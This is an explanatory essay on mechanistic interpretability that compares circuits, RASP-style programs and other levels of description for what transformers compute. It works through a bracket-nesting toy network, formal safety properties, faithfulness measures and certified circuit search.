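# Choosing a level of description for what a neural network computes

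## Networks, descriptions and safety properties

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. Its developers choose the general form of the function and a training procedure, which adjusts the numbers until the outputs fit the training data. Nobody writes down how the finished network arrives at its answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of trained networks, try to work this out. They record what they find as a diagram of the parts that matter, a short program, a machine with a handful of states, a set of causally linked variables, or sometimes a single sentence.

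These forms of description leave out different things, so they support different conclusions. A sentence that explains a network's answer to an ordinary input well may not help someone who needs to know that the network will never give a certain answer to any input.

### Inside a transformer

Most work on this question concerns transformers, the type of network used in today's large language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of symbols and outputs, at every position, a score for each symbol that might come next. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed once training ends. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes from an input, and they differ from input to input.

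Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, set out the computation for networks built like GPT-2, an OpenAI language model of 2019 whose design many research models copy. At each position $i$ the network holds a vector, that is, a list of numbers of fixed length (the network's width). The vector starts as the sum of one vector for the symbol at that position and one for the position itself:

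$$y_i = E_{x_i} + P_i$$

A stack of layers then adds to it. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from one position to another. Head $h$ computes a score for every pair of positions $i$ and $j$, with $j$ no later than $i$, and converts the scores into positive shares $\alpha^h_{ij}$ that sum to one over $j$. It then adds to position $i$ a weighted average of the vectors found at the positions up to $i$:

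$$Y_i = y_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} \alpha^h_{ij}\, V_h\, y_j, \qquad \alpha^h_{ij} \propto \exp\!\left(y_i^{\top} Q_h^{\top} K_h\, y_j\right)$$

The matrices $Q_h$, $K_h$ and $V_h$ hold the head's weights. After the heads comes a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a small network $\psi$ that works on each position separately and adds its own nonlinear function of the vector, giving $Y_i + \psi(Y_i)$. When the last layer has finished, one more matrix turns the vector at each position into scores for the possible next symbols. (The equations omit layer normalisation, a rescaling of the vector before each of these steps.)

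Heads and MLPs only add to the running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. Anything one layer adds is available to every later layer. A contribution can therefore travel from input to output by many routes, through some heads and past others, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers.

### The bracket task

One small network can serve as an example throughout. Its inputs are strings of a single kind of bracket, with "a" for opening and "b" for closing. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) defines the depth at any point as the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. A string is well nested if its depth never falls below zero and ends at zero. The task allows only well-nested strings whose depth never exceeds four. After each symbol, the network must output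 the set of symbols allowed next: "a" if the depth is below four, "b" if it is above zero, and an end marker if it is zero.

| Symbols so far | Depth | Legal next symbols |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0 | a, end |
| a | 1 | a, b |
| a a a a | 4 | b |
| a a a a b | 3 | a, b |
| a b | 0 | a, end |

Training a network to predict the legal next symbols requires only legal strings. A network that gets every set of legal next symbols right also decides which strings belong to the language, because a string belongs exactly when each of its symbols is legal where it stands. Training a network to classify whole strings as legal or illegal requires illegal strings too, and *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) points out how hard it is to choose them so that no shortcut separates them from the legal ones. Huang and colleagues found that their networks learned shortcuts on bracket languages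 even when the illegal strings came from a method designed to prevent this.

The network that Huang and colleagues trained on this task has one layer, two attention heads and a width of 256. They trained it on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested it on longer ones, counting a string as correct only if the network got every symbol right at every position. It scored 100% on strings of up to 100 symbols and 98.3% on strings of 101 to 150. It performed better on long strings than any other version they trained.

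### Why the weights are not yet an explanation

The single layer of the bracket network has roughly 800,000 weights if it follows GPT-2's usual proportions. Anyone who has the weights can compute the output for any string, and can change any activation midway to see the effect. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat it as the peculiar feature of mechanistic interpretability that researchers observe a system with perfect precision and repeat every experiment exactly, yet still do not understand it. Biology has a milder version of this problem. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, note that a complete map of the neurons and connections of the worm *C. elegans* did not by itself explain how the worm behaves.

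What the weights lack as an explanation depends on what the explanation is for. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, count a network as understood when knowing its mechanisms lets people predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach other practical goals such as controlling it. The weights allow prediction, but only by running the whole network on each input. They provide no shorter way to find out which of the long strings the network will get wrong, or whether the failures have anything in common.

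The weights also don't come sorted into meaningful parts. Engineers build transformers from neurons, heads and layers, but Sharkey and colleagues reviewed evidence that single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers still dispute how far this holds, but an analyst cannot simply assume that these units correspond to the steps in the network's method.

### Vocabulary, link and scope

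A description of a network is a simpler object that someone offers as an account of what the network computes. To understand what they are claiming, a reader needs to know the description's vocabulary, its link to the network and its scope.

A description's vocabulary is the set of things it mentions, such as heads and connections, program instructions, or depth. The link is the stated relation between those things and the network. A weak link, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioural faithfulness, requires only that the description and the network produce the same outputs. A stronger link, which they call explanatory faithfulness, also requires the steps in between to correspond. They define explanatory faithfulness by how closely the explanation's intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer. Their definition also specifies the scope, which is the distribution of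 inputs on which the description is supposed to hold. For example, a description may be perfectly faithful on strings of up to 100 brackets but wrong on strings of 140.

For the bracket network, the main kinds of description would run roughly as follows.

| Kind of description | What it would state about the bracket network |
|---|---|
| Circuit | The path from the attention heads through the MLP to the output produces the legal sets, and the direct path from the current symbol to the output can go. |
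| Program | Compute the share of each symbol in the string so far, then apply thresholds to those shares. |
| Finite-state machine | There are five states, one for each depth from zero to four; "a" moves up one state and "b" moves down one. |
| Algorithmic summary | The network compares the number of opening brackets with the number of closing ones. |
| Causal model | A variable for depth depends on the input, the legal set depends on that variable, and setting the variable by hand changes the legal set to match. |

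The entries do not contradict one another, and with a weak enough link all of them could be true at once, but they imply very different things about the network. The causal model implies that some quantity inside the network stands for depth, and an experimenter can look for it, whereas the five-state machine, offered as a match in outputs, implies nothing about whether such a quantity exists.

### Marr's three levels

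The neuroscientist David Marr proposed that any information-processing system can be analyzed at three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the procedure and the representations it uses, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Marr and colleagues illustrate the levels with a cash register. At the computational level, it adds numbers. At the algorithmic level, it may add decimal digits from right to left, carrying as needed, or it may add in binary. At the implementation level, it may use gears or silicon.

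The scheme is a useful reminder that "how does it work?" can be several questions, and that answering one leaves the others open. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) stress that different algorithms can produce the same capacity, so testing what a network can do will not by itself reveal how it does it. They also warn that many studies locate the parts that cause a behaviour without specifying what those parts do.

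Neural networks fit Marr's levels badly in at least two places, one of which is the border between algorithm and implementation. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) put artificial neurons and circuits at the implementation level, where they say much remains to be discovered. Ayonrinde and Jaburi instead take that level to be matrix multiplications and the chips that run them, and say researchers already know essentially everything about it. Both readings are reasonable, which suggests that the border is not sharp, and Ku and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks blur it. Vilas and colleagues add a level of basic operations between algorithm and implementation. They also treat the choice between neurons, circuits and larger modules as separate from Marr's levels.

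The top level also fits badly. A cash register has a designer who meant it to add, but "what it computes" for a trained network may mean either the function that training rewarded or the function that the weights define, and the two can differ. Ku and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in ordinary text. "It counts letters" therefore describes the task well but is a poor description of the function. The bracket network has the same mismatch on a small scale, since its output departs from the rule on 1.7% of long strings.

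### Keeping fewer parts, or merging states

Every description leaves out information, and there are two basic ways to do this. The forum post *Subsets and quotients in interpretability* names them with terms from mathematics. A subset keeps some elements of a collection exactly and drops the rest, while a quotient keeps the whole collection but treats certain elements as the same. One chapter of a book is like a subset because it fixes every word of that chapter and nothing about the others. A summary is like a quotient because it constrains every chapter a little without fixing the wording.

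The subset approach, applied to a network, explains a few components in full, usually ones chosen because they account for behaviour on a narrow class of inputs. The quotient approach describes the whole network coarsely. If the network computes a function $f$ from inputs $X$ to outputs $Y$, the subset approach tends to yield $f$ restricted to some smaller set $X' \subset X$. The quotient approach tends to yield $q \circ f$, where $q$ is a map that groups outputs, so it can predict some feature of the output on many inputs, but never the exact output. The two approaches converge as the subset grows and the groups shrink. The post gives the example of a small network for modular addition whose recovered algorithm covers nearly everything the network does.

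The author offers the match between parts and inputs only as an intuition, and a reader reverses it in a comment under the post. The reader notes that a small part of a network acts as a simple filter on a great many inputs, while a high-level model holds only on a subset of inputs, its domain of validity. The objection seems right. Knowing how much of the mechanism a description keeps is not enough to tell where the description holds, which is a good reason to state its scope separately.

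Two strings can have the same legal next symbols and still be wrong to merge. In the bracket example, a description can safely treat "a" and "a b a" as the same, because both have depth one and every continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other. Merging "a" and "a a a" would be a mistake, even though their legal next symbols are also the same. After one more "a", the second string is at depth four, where another "a" is illegal, while the first is only at depth two.

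### Typical inputs, all inputs and safety properties

People want descriptions of a network for two purposes. One is to explain a behaviour, such as why the network gave a particular answer or how it handles a class of problems. A description that holds on typical inputs is often enough for this, even if it has occasional exceptions. The other is to establish a claim about every input in scope, which a description cannot do if it has even one exception, however rare.

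Testing can't rule out every failure unless the scope is tiny. There are $(3^{49}+1)/2$, or about $1.2 \times 10^{23}$, well-nested strings of exactly 100 brackets with depth at most four. If a tester draws 10,000 of them at random and finds no error, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 of all such strings cause one. That is an excellent result for most uses, but up to about $3.6 \times 10^{19}$ strings could still fail, and an adversary would need to find only one of them.

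The claims about all inputs that matter most here are safety properties, a term from the study of computer programs. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, used it for a property which "states that something will not happen". Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made this exact. They treat one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states $\sigma$ (repeating the last state if the program stops) and a property $P$ as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if all its runs lie in the set. $P$ is a safety property if every run outside it goes wrong at some definite point, after which no continuation $\beta$ can repair it:

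$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\; \forall \beta:\ \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ states of the run. The counterpart is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens and which no finite stretch of a run can violate. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

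*Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (Lampson, 2020) notes that for a program that takes one input and returns one result, safety is partial correctness: if the program returns a result, the result has the right relation to the input. A transformer's pass over its input always finishes after a fixed number of steps, so liveness is guaranteed. "The network never marks the end as legal while a bracket is still open" is thus a safety property of the bracket network, and one position in one string would be enough to refute it. We can't tell from the 98.3% score whether the property holds, because the score doesn't identify which symbols the network got wrong in the failing strings. Proving the property from a description requires a sound abstraction, which is a description that rules out only what the network never does.

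"AI safety" in ordinary use is much wider than safety in the formal sense. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them, and it includes verifying that a system works as specified as one item within development. A system can have a formal safety property and still be useless or harmful. For example, a network that never marks any symbol as legal would satisfy the property about open brackets. Many of the harms that worry people also have no agreed formal statement to prove. In work on deception by AI systems, He and colleagues list how to define lying formally for such a system among the open questions.

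## Circuits as descriptions

A circuit describes a network using only some of its parts. To specify one, an analyst first draws the network as a computation graph, with a node for each component and an edge wherever one component's output feeds into another. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph $C$ of this graph $G$ that researchers believe drives the network's behaviour on some task.

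The analyst decides how fine the graph should be. A coarse graph of the bracket network has five nodes: the input, the two attention heads, the MLP and the output. It has nine edges, because every component can read what earlier ones added to the residual stream. The circuit suggested earlier for this network does not include the edge that runs directly from the input to the output.

When an analyst leaves a component out of a circuit, later components still need a value from it, so the analyst has to supply one. Hadad and colleagues write $f_C(x \mid \overline{C} = \alpha)$ for the output on input $x$ when the circuit $C$ runs as usual and everything outside it, $\overline{C}$, stays fixed at the values $\alpha$.

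### Finding a circuit step by step

The search starts from a behaviour and a way to measure it. After "a a a a" the bracket network is at depth four, so another "a" is illegal. A suitable measure is the score the network gives to "a".

Next, the analyst picks a contrast input, which should resemble the first except in the respect that matters. The string "a a b a" has the same length and last symbol, but its depth is two, so another "a" is legal.

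In patching, the analyst runs the network on both strings and stores the activations. They then run it again on "a a a a", but replace the output of one component, say the first head, with its value on "a a b a". If the score for "a" rises, the head carries information that distinguishes the two strings. Ablation is a blunter test. The analyst replaces the component's output with zero, or with its average over many inputs, to see how the network behaves without it.

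Pruning uses these single tests to find a circuit. Testing every combination of components is feasible only for tiny networks. Even the smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads, which makes about $2 \times 10^{43}$ possible sets of heads. Many methods therefore search greedily. They start with the whole graph, go through the components from the output backwards, and drop each one whose removal changes the result by less than a chosen tolerance. The analyst then measures the circuit's faithfulness by running it alone and comparing its outputs with the full network's.

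The choice of contrast input affects what the search can find. Both strings above end in "a", so the direct edge from the current symbol to the output carries the same value in both, and patching it changes nothing, however the network uses it. Testing whether that edge can be removed requires a contrast input with a different last symbol, such as "a a a b". A circuit found by patching explains the difference between two sets of inputs, so it can omit components that the network needs for both.

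### A circuit of heads in GPT-2

The best-known early example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how the smallest GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The researchers measured the gap between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John", and ablated attention heads by replacing their outputs with averages over similar sentences with three different names.

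The circuit has 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others use that signal to shift the attention of later heads away from "John", and the later heads copy the name they still attend to. The full network's average logit gap between the right name and the repeated one was 3.56, which means odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name. The circuit alone reached 87% of that gap, which means odds of about 22 to 1.

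When the researchers removed the heads that copy the name, other heads that had contributed little took over the copying. Ablating components one at a time can therefore make a component look dispensable when the network normally depends on it.

### Attribution graphs on a production model

By 2025 researchers could draw circuits for a commercial model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. The nodes in their circuit graphs are learned features. To get these, they trained a second network to reproduce the output of the model's MLPs using 30 million substitute units, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of the features have a recognisable meaning, such as "Texas".

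The substitute doesn't match the original perfectly, so for each prompt the researchers add error nodes, which make up the difference but have no interpretation. They also copy the attention patterns from the original model's run. They then compute how strongly each feature contributes to later ones, prune the weak contributions, and group related features by hand. The result, an attribution graph, applies to only one prompt because the error nodes and attention patterns change with the input.

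One of their prompts asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph has a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". It also has a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step reasoning. To test the graph on the original model, the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". Arora, Wu and colleagues found very similar two-step circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026). The circuitry is less likely to be a quirk of one network or one tool because it appears in two different models. However, *ADAG* (2026), which tries to automate the interpretation of such graphs, notes that people had interpreted both sets by hand.

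A second case involved a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature led the model to write a different line ending in "habit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

These examples are selected successes. The researchers estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. The forum post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* measures how much such graphs miss on two prompts about capitals, which are among the best-understood cases. Its simplified graphs averaged 0.53 on a score for how much of the influence from input to output passes through the features they keep,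 so nearly half went through parts that the graphs leave unexplained.

Such a graph can be very useful for explaining one answer, especially when an intervention confirms it. It is much weaker evidence that a model contains nothing dangerous. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would quite likely miss safety-relevant computation, so failing to find a problem should change anyone's opinion only modestly. Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from its long-term aim of decomposing models completely and towards work likely to help with safety within 18 months, as Lindsey (2026) reported in December in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

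### Heads, features or neurons

Wang and colleagues used attention heads as nodes, and Lindsey and colleagues used learned features. The neurons inside the MLPs are the obvious alternative, since they are already part of the network and require no second model. Anthropic (2023) argued against them because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over several neurons. Learned features were meant to undo this mixing. Their drawback is that the circuit describes a substitute model, and the analyst has to show separately that the original works the same way.

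In late 2026 several groups again argued for describing networks in terms of neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and between 2% and 4% remain unexplained. In Cammarata's account, most apparent mixtures of jobs arise because a neuron's job broadens during training. One neuron first detected the letter pair "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", where the "i" and the "y" are not adjacent. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

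Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but in both cases it adds the name "John" (the tool is John the Ripper). They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases, and that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

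Because of the words "at once", a neuron that contributes one concept in some contexts and an unrelated one in others would pass this test. A circuit for a single prompt can still be drawn, but a description covering every input would have to list all of the neuron's roles and when each applies. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues looked for such roles in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They found that most neurons had a single role or one that heavily outweighed the others, though some were genuinely polysemantic.

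Readable nodes also don't guarantee a readable graph. In the model Tigges and colleagues studied, the expert layers are MLPs, only some of which are active for each token (a word or piece of a word). When they zeroed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in these layers, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same error limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the count rose from about 14,000 neurons per token in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest.

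Those totals cover everything that goes into predicting a token, but the circuit for one behaviour may be far smaller. Arora and colleagues found that neurons are as sparse a basis as learned features, and traced circuits on them directly. The evidence seems to make neurons a reasonable default for nodes, especially since using them removes one layer of approximation, but it doesn't show that anyone can read a whole model. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

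### Templates and lengths

Researchers usually identify a circuit using a narrow set of inputs, whatever its nodes are. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from templates, so the 26 heads they found account for the model's behavior on sentences of that pattern. The model might use other heads if the question of who received the drink were worded differently.

Circuits are also hard to apply to inputs of different lengths, because components often matter only at certain positions. In the rhyming example, changing the features for planned words affected the rhyme only when the change was made at the line break. An analyst can capture this by giving each component a separate node at each position, but the circuit then fits only inputs with the same layout. A circuit drawn this way from bracket strings of four symbols has no node for the hundredth symbol. If the analyst ignores positions,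 the circuit applies to strings of any length, but a head that matters at one position has to be included at every position.

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025), by Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, describes a way to take position into account when searching for circuits, even if the examples differ in length. The analyst, or a language model, divides each example into spans that play the same role across examples, such as the first name or the second mention of a name. The search then treats each span as one position, however many words it contains. Haklay and colleagues found that this gave a better trade-off between circuit size and faithfulness than ignoring positions did.

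The method extends a circuit to every input that fits the same sequence of roles. For the bracket task, one could use two spans, the earlier symbols and the current one, and the circuit would then apply at any length. It would still be a list of components. A claim about strings of 140 symbols depends on the rule those components follow to turn the symbols into a legal set, and stating that rule takes something more like a program.

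### What the faithfulness score depends on

The 87% figure for the GPT-2 circuit comes from comparing two averages. A circuit that overshoots the full model on half the sentences and undershoots it by the same amount on the other half would score 100% while being wrong on every sentence. Averaging the size of the error on each input avoids this cancellation, but the result still covers only the sampled inputs.

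The faithfulness score also depends on which values replace the parts left out of the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showed in 2024 that seemingly minor choices about how to ablate can change the score. Setting a component's output to zero is convenient, but if the component never outputs zero in normal use, the test puts the network into a state it would not otherwise reach.

A small example from Hadad and colleagues shows how a greedy search can miss a smaller circuit. A network has three hidden units and an input $x$ between 0 and 1. The first two units both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, which equals $x$ on this range, and the third passes $x$ through. The network outputs the first minus the second plus the third, which equals $x$. Setting any one unit to zero makes the output wrong, so a greedy search returns the whole network. But the third unit is enough by itself, because the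 first two cancel each other.

Even an untrained network can yield a plausible circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reviews cases in which standard methods, including causal ones, produced convincing explanations of randomly initialised networks. It recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against explicit alternatives. An untrained network is an obvious first comparison.

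### Circuits with provable guarantees

Hadad and colleagues replace sampling with proof. Their first guarantee, input robustness, requires the circuit to agree with the network throughout a continuous region $\mathcal{Z}$ made up of small neighbourhoods around chosen inputs:

$$\forall z \in \mathcal{Z}:\quad \lVert f_C(z \mid \overline{C}=\alpha) - f_G(z) \rVert \le \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the largest error allowed, and the values $\alpha$ outside the circuit stay fixed. Patching robustness varies those values instead. For each chosen input $x_j$, it requires

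$$\forall \alpha \in \mathcal{H}_{\overline{C}}(\mathcal{Z}):\quad \lVert f_C(x_j \mid \overline{C}=\alpha) - f_G(x_j) \rVert \le \delta$$

where $\mathcal{H}_{\overline{C}}(\mathcal{Z})$ contains all the values that the parts outside the circuit take on inputs in $\mathcal{Z}$. A circuit that passes no longer owes its score to a lucky choice between zeros and averages.

To check input robustness, the researchers join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. They pass this to α,β-CROWN, a verifier that computes bounds on a network's outputs over a region of inputs. To check patching robustness, they run the circuit on one input and the full network on another, which supplies the values for the components outside the circuit. A greedy search then drops a component only if the verifier proves that the smaller circuit still meets the requirement.

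They tested this on four image networks, using neurons as components in the digit network and convolutional filters (small pattern detectors) in the others. For each circuit, they chose three images and compared the certified search with an ordinary one that checked only those images. In the table, "robust" is the share of the ordinary search's circuits that stayed within the allowed error across the whole neighbourhood.

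| Task | Components in network | Size, ordinary search | Robust, ordinary search | Size, certified search | Time, certified search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runway images | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

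Every certified circuit was robust, with at most about three extra components on average. The ordinary search took under a third of a second. Patching gave a similar result. When the outside values varied, all the certified circuits stayed within the allowed error, compared with between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages.

Their remaining guarantee concerns size. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four senses in which a circuit can be minimal. These senses differ in a toy network with two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six components. Component $v_1$ outputs $x_2$, while $v_2$ and $v_3$ each output $x_1$. Components $v_4$ and $v_5$ each output $x_1 \oplus x_2$, where $\oplus$ gives 1 if exactly one of its two arguments is 1, and $v_6$ always outputs 0. The network combines all six outputs with $\oplus$, and the result always equals $x_2$.

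| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one component whose removal breaks the circuit. | All six components ($v_1$ is needed, $v_6$ is not) |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it. | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any component or group of components breaks it. | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components. | $v_1$ |

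The last two circuits both match the network on every input and share no components, so even perfect faithfulness doesn't single out one circuit.

The kind of minimality a greedy search achieves depends on whether its test of faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a circuit that passes never makes it fail. A test that uses zero ablation is not monotonic. In the example with three hidden units, the third unit alone passes, but adding the first makes the output $2x$, so the circuit fails. With a monotonic test, a single greedy pass always ends in a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the final circuit contained a smaller faithful circuit that lacked some component $c$. When the search tried removing $c$, the remaining components still included the smaller circuit, so they would have passed the test and the search would have removed $c$.

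Hadad and colleagues prove that requiring input and patching robustness together gives a monotonic test under two conditions. The patching region must include the input region, and values taken from different inputs must always be able to occur together on some input in the region. Real networks may not satisfy the second condition, since two components may depend on the same pixels. When both conditions hold, the test is monotonic because a component outside the circuit may take any value in its range, while a component inside takes only its actual value for the current input. Adding a component to the circuit therefore only removes possibilities that the verifier had already checked.

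Even a subset-minimal circuit may not be the smallest. To bound how small a circuit could be, the researchers collect sets of components whose removal breaks the full network. Under a monotonic test, every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each set, so the size of the smallest selection that includes one from each is a lower limit on circuit size. In some runs on the digit network, the greedy circuit met this limit, which proves that no smaller circuit would be faithful.

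All these proofs cover small regions and small networks. Current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models, and the digit results above allow each pixel value to change by at most 0.01. When Hadad and colleagues raised that limit to 0.05, none of the ordinary circuits remained robust, and the certified ones grew to an average of 28.8 of the network's 31 neurons. For the runway network, the circuit included 7.9 of the 8 filters when the limit was doubled from 0.005 to 0.01.

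## Programs as descriptions

A program can express one rule for inputs of every length, such as "compare the number of opening and closing brackets so far". Describing a transformer this way requires a programming language whose steps correspond to what a transformer does, and a method for deriving a program from the weights.

### RASP and its three operations

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced such a language, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing). A RASP program starts from two sequences, the input symbols (`tokens`) and their positions counted from zero (`indices`). It builds new sequences of the same length with three basic operations.

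| Operation | What it does | Example on three positions | Part of a transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element-wise | Applies a function at each position separately | `indices + 1` gives 1, 2, 3 | MLP |
| Select | Marks, for each position, which positions it should read from | `select(indices, indices, <=)` marks each position and all earlier ones | Attention pattern of a head |
| Aggregate | Averages a sequence over the marked positions | Averaging 10, 20, 30 over those marks gives 10, 15, 20 | Weighted average that a head computes |

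A RASP selector gives every marked position the same weight, while a real attention head can weight positions unevenly. But RASP and transformers share an important restriction, in that neither has loops whose number of repetitions depends on the input.

Two lines of RASP compute the share of opening brackets so far:

```
prevs   = select(indices, indices, <=)
share_a = aggregate(prevs, 1 if tokens == "a" else 0)
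```

On "a a b", the share of "a" so far is 1, 1, 2/3. If "a" is an opening bracket and "b" a closing one, subtracting the share of "b" gives a number that is positive while some bracket is open, zero when the brackets balance, and negative when there are too many closing ones. Weiss and colleagues built a bracket checker on this difference.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a working transformer. The compiler reserves separate directions in the residual stream for each variable in the program, so the role of every part is known in advance. Researchers can run an interpretability method on such a network and compare the result with the program that was compiled.

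Trained networks don't come with a known program to check against, but there was a theoretical reason to look for programs inside them. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) treats short RASP programs as functions that transformers can easily represent. This led to the conjecture that if a short RASP program solves a task, a transformer trained on short inputs will also solve it on longer ones. Huang and colleagues wanted to know whether networks that generalise this way contain short programs.

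### An exact translation, and its size

The target language, D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), keeps the three operations but lets attention weights vary, as they do in a real transformer. It starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`. At each position, `token` is a list with a 1 in the entry for the current symbol and 0 everywhere else, and `pos` encodes the position in the same way. The first layer's input vector is $y_i = E\,\text{token}_i + P\,\text{pos}_i$, where the columns of $E$ and $P$ are the network's vectors for symbols and positions.

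Substituting this into the formula for a head's attention score splits the score into four parts. With $S = Q_h^{\top} K_h$,

$$y_i^{\top} S\, y_j = \text{token}_i^{\top} (E^{\top} S E)\, \text{token}_j + \text{token}_i^{\top} (E^{\top} S P)\, \text{pos}_j + \text{pos}_i^{\top} (P^{\top} S E)\, \text{token}_j + \text{pos}_i^{\top} (P^{\top} S P)\, \text{pos}_j$$

Each part becomes one `select` line. The matrix $E^{\top} S E$ is a table with one row and one column per symbol, and it shows, for example, how strongly a "b" attends to an earlier "a". The table's size doesn't depend on the network's width of 256, so a person may be able to read it. An `aggregate` line then averages each variable using the head's attention weights, an element-wise line stands for the MLP, and `project` lines turn the variables into scores for the next symbol.

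Layer normalisation prevents the running vector from splitting cleanly into separate contributions, because it divides the vector by the spread of its entries, and that spread changes with the input. Huang and colleagues prove that if a fixed multiplier can replace this division without changing the network's behaviour, the resulting D-RASP program computes exactly the same function as the network. In practice, they fit the multipliers and check how well the altered network matches the original.

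The exact program can be enormous. Each head adds an averaged copy of every existing variable, and the researchers also split each MLP into separate functions of one variable each, which doubles the count. With four heads, the number of variables therefore grows tenfold per layer, from 2 to 20,000 over four layers. Each head also needs a `select` line for every pair of variables. For the task of finding the most frequent symbol in a string, a one-layer network with four heads translates into 56 lines, and a four-layer one into 16,201,616. The same formula gives 32 lines for the bracket network.

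### Cutting the program down

Huang and colleagues prune in three stages, without ever writing out the millions of lines. They first remove connections between whole components, as in a circuit search, then the separate paths that remain, and finally individual terms in the attention scores. Each removable piece has a gate, and training adjusts the gates to keep the output close to the original network's while leaving as few pieces as possible. When a gate closes, a learned constant replaces the missing value, so the analyst does not have to choose between zero and an average as the replacement.

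To make the remaining lines readable, the method next replaces them with simple operations from a library, such as "attend to the previous position" or "attend to the same symbol", wherever the program still matches the network afterwards. In the published programs, this works for only 34% of `select` operations, 30% of `project` operations and 19% of element-wise operations. For the rest, a person has to read a table of numbers or look at sample inputs and outputs.

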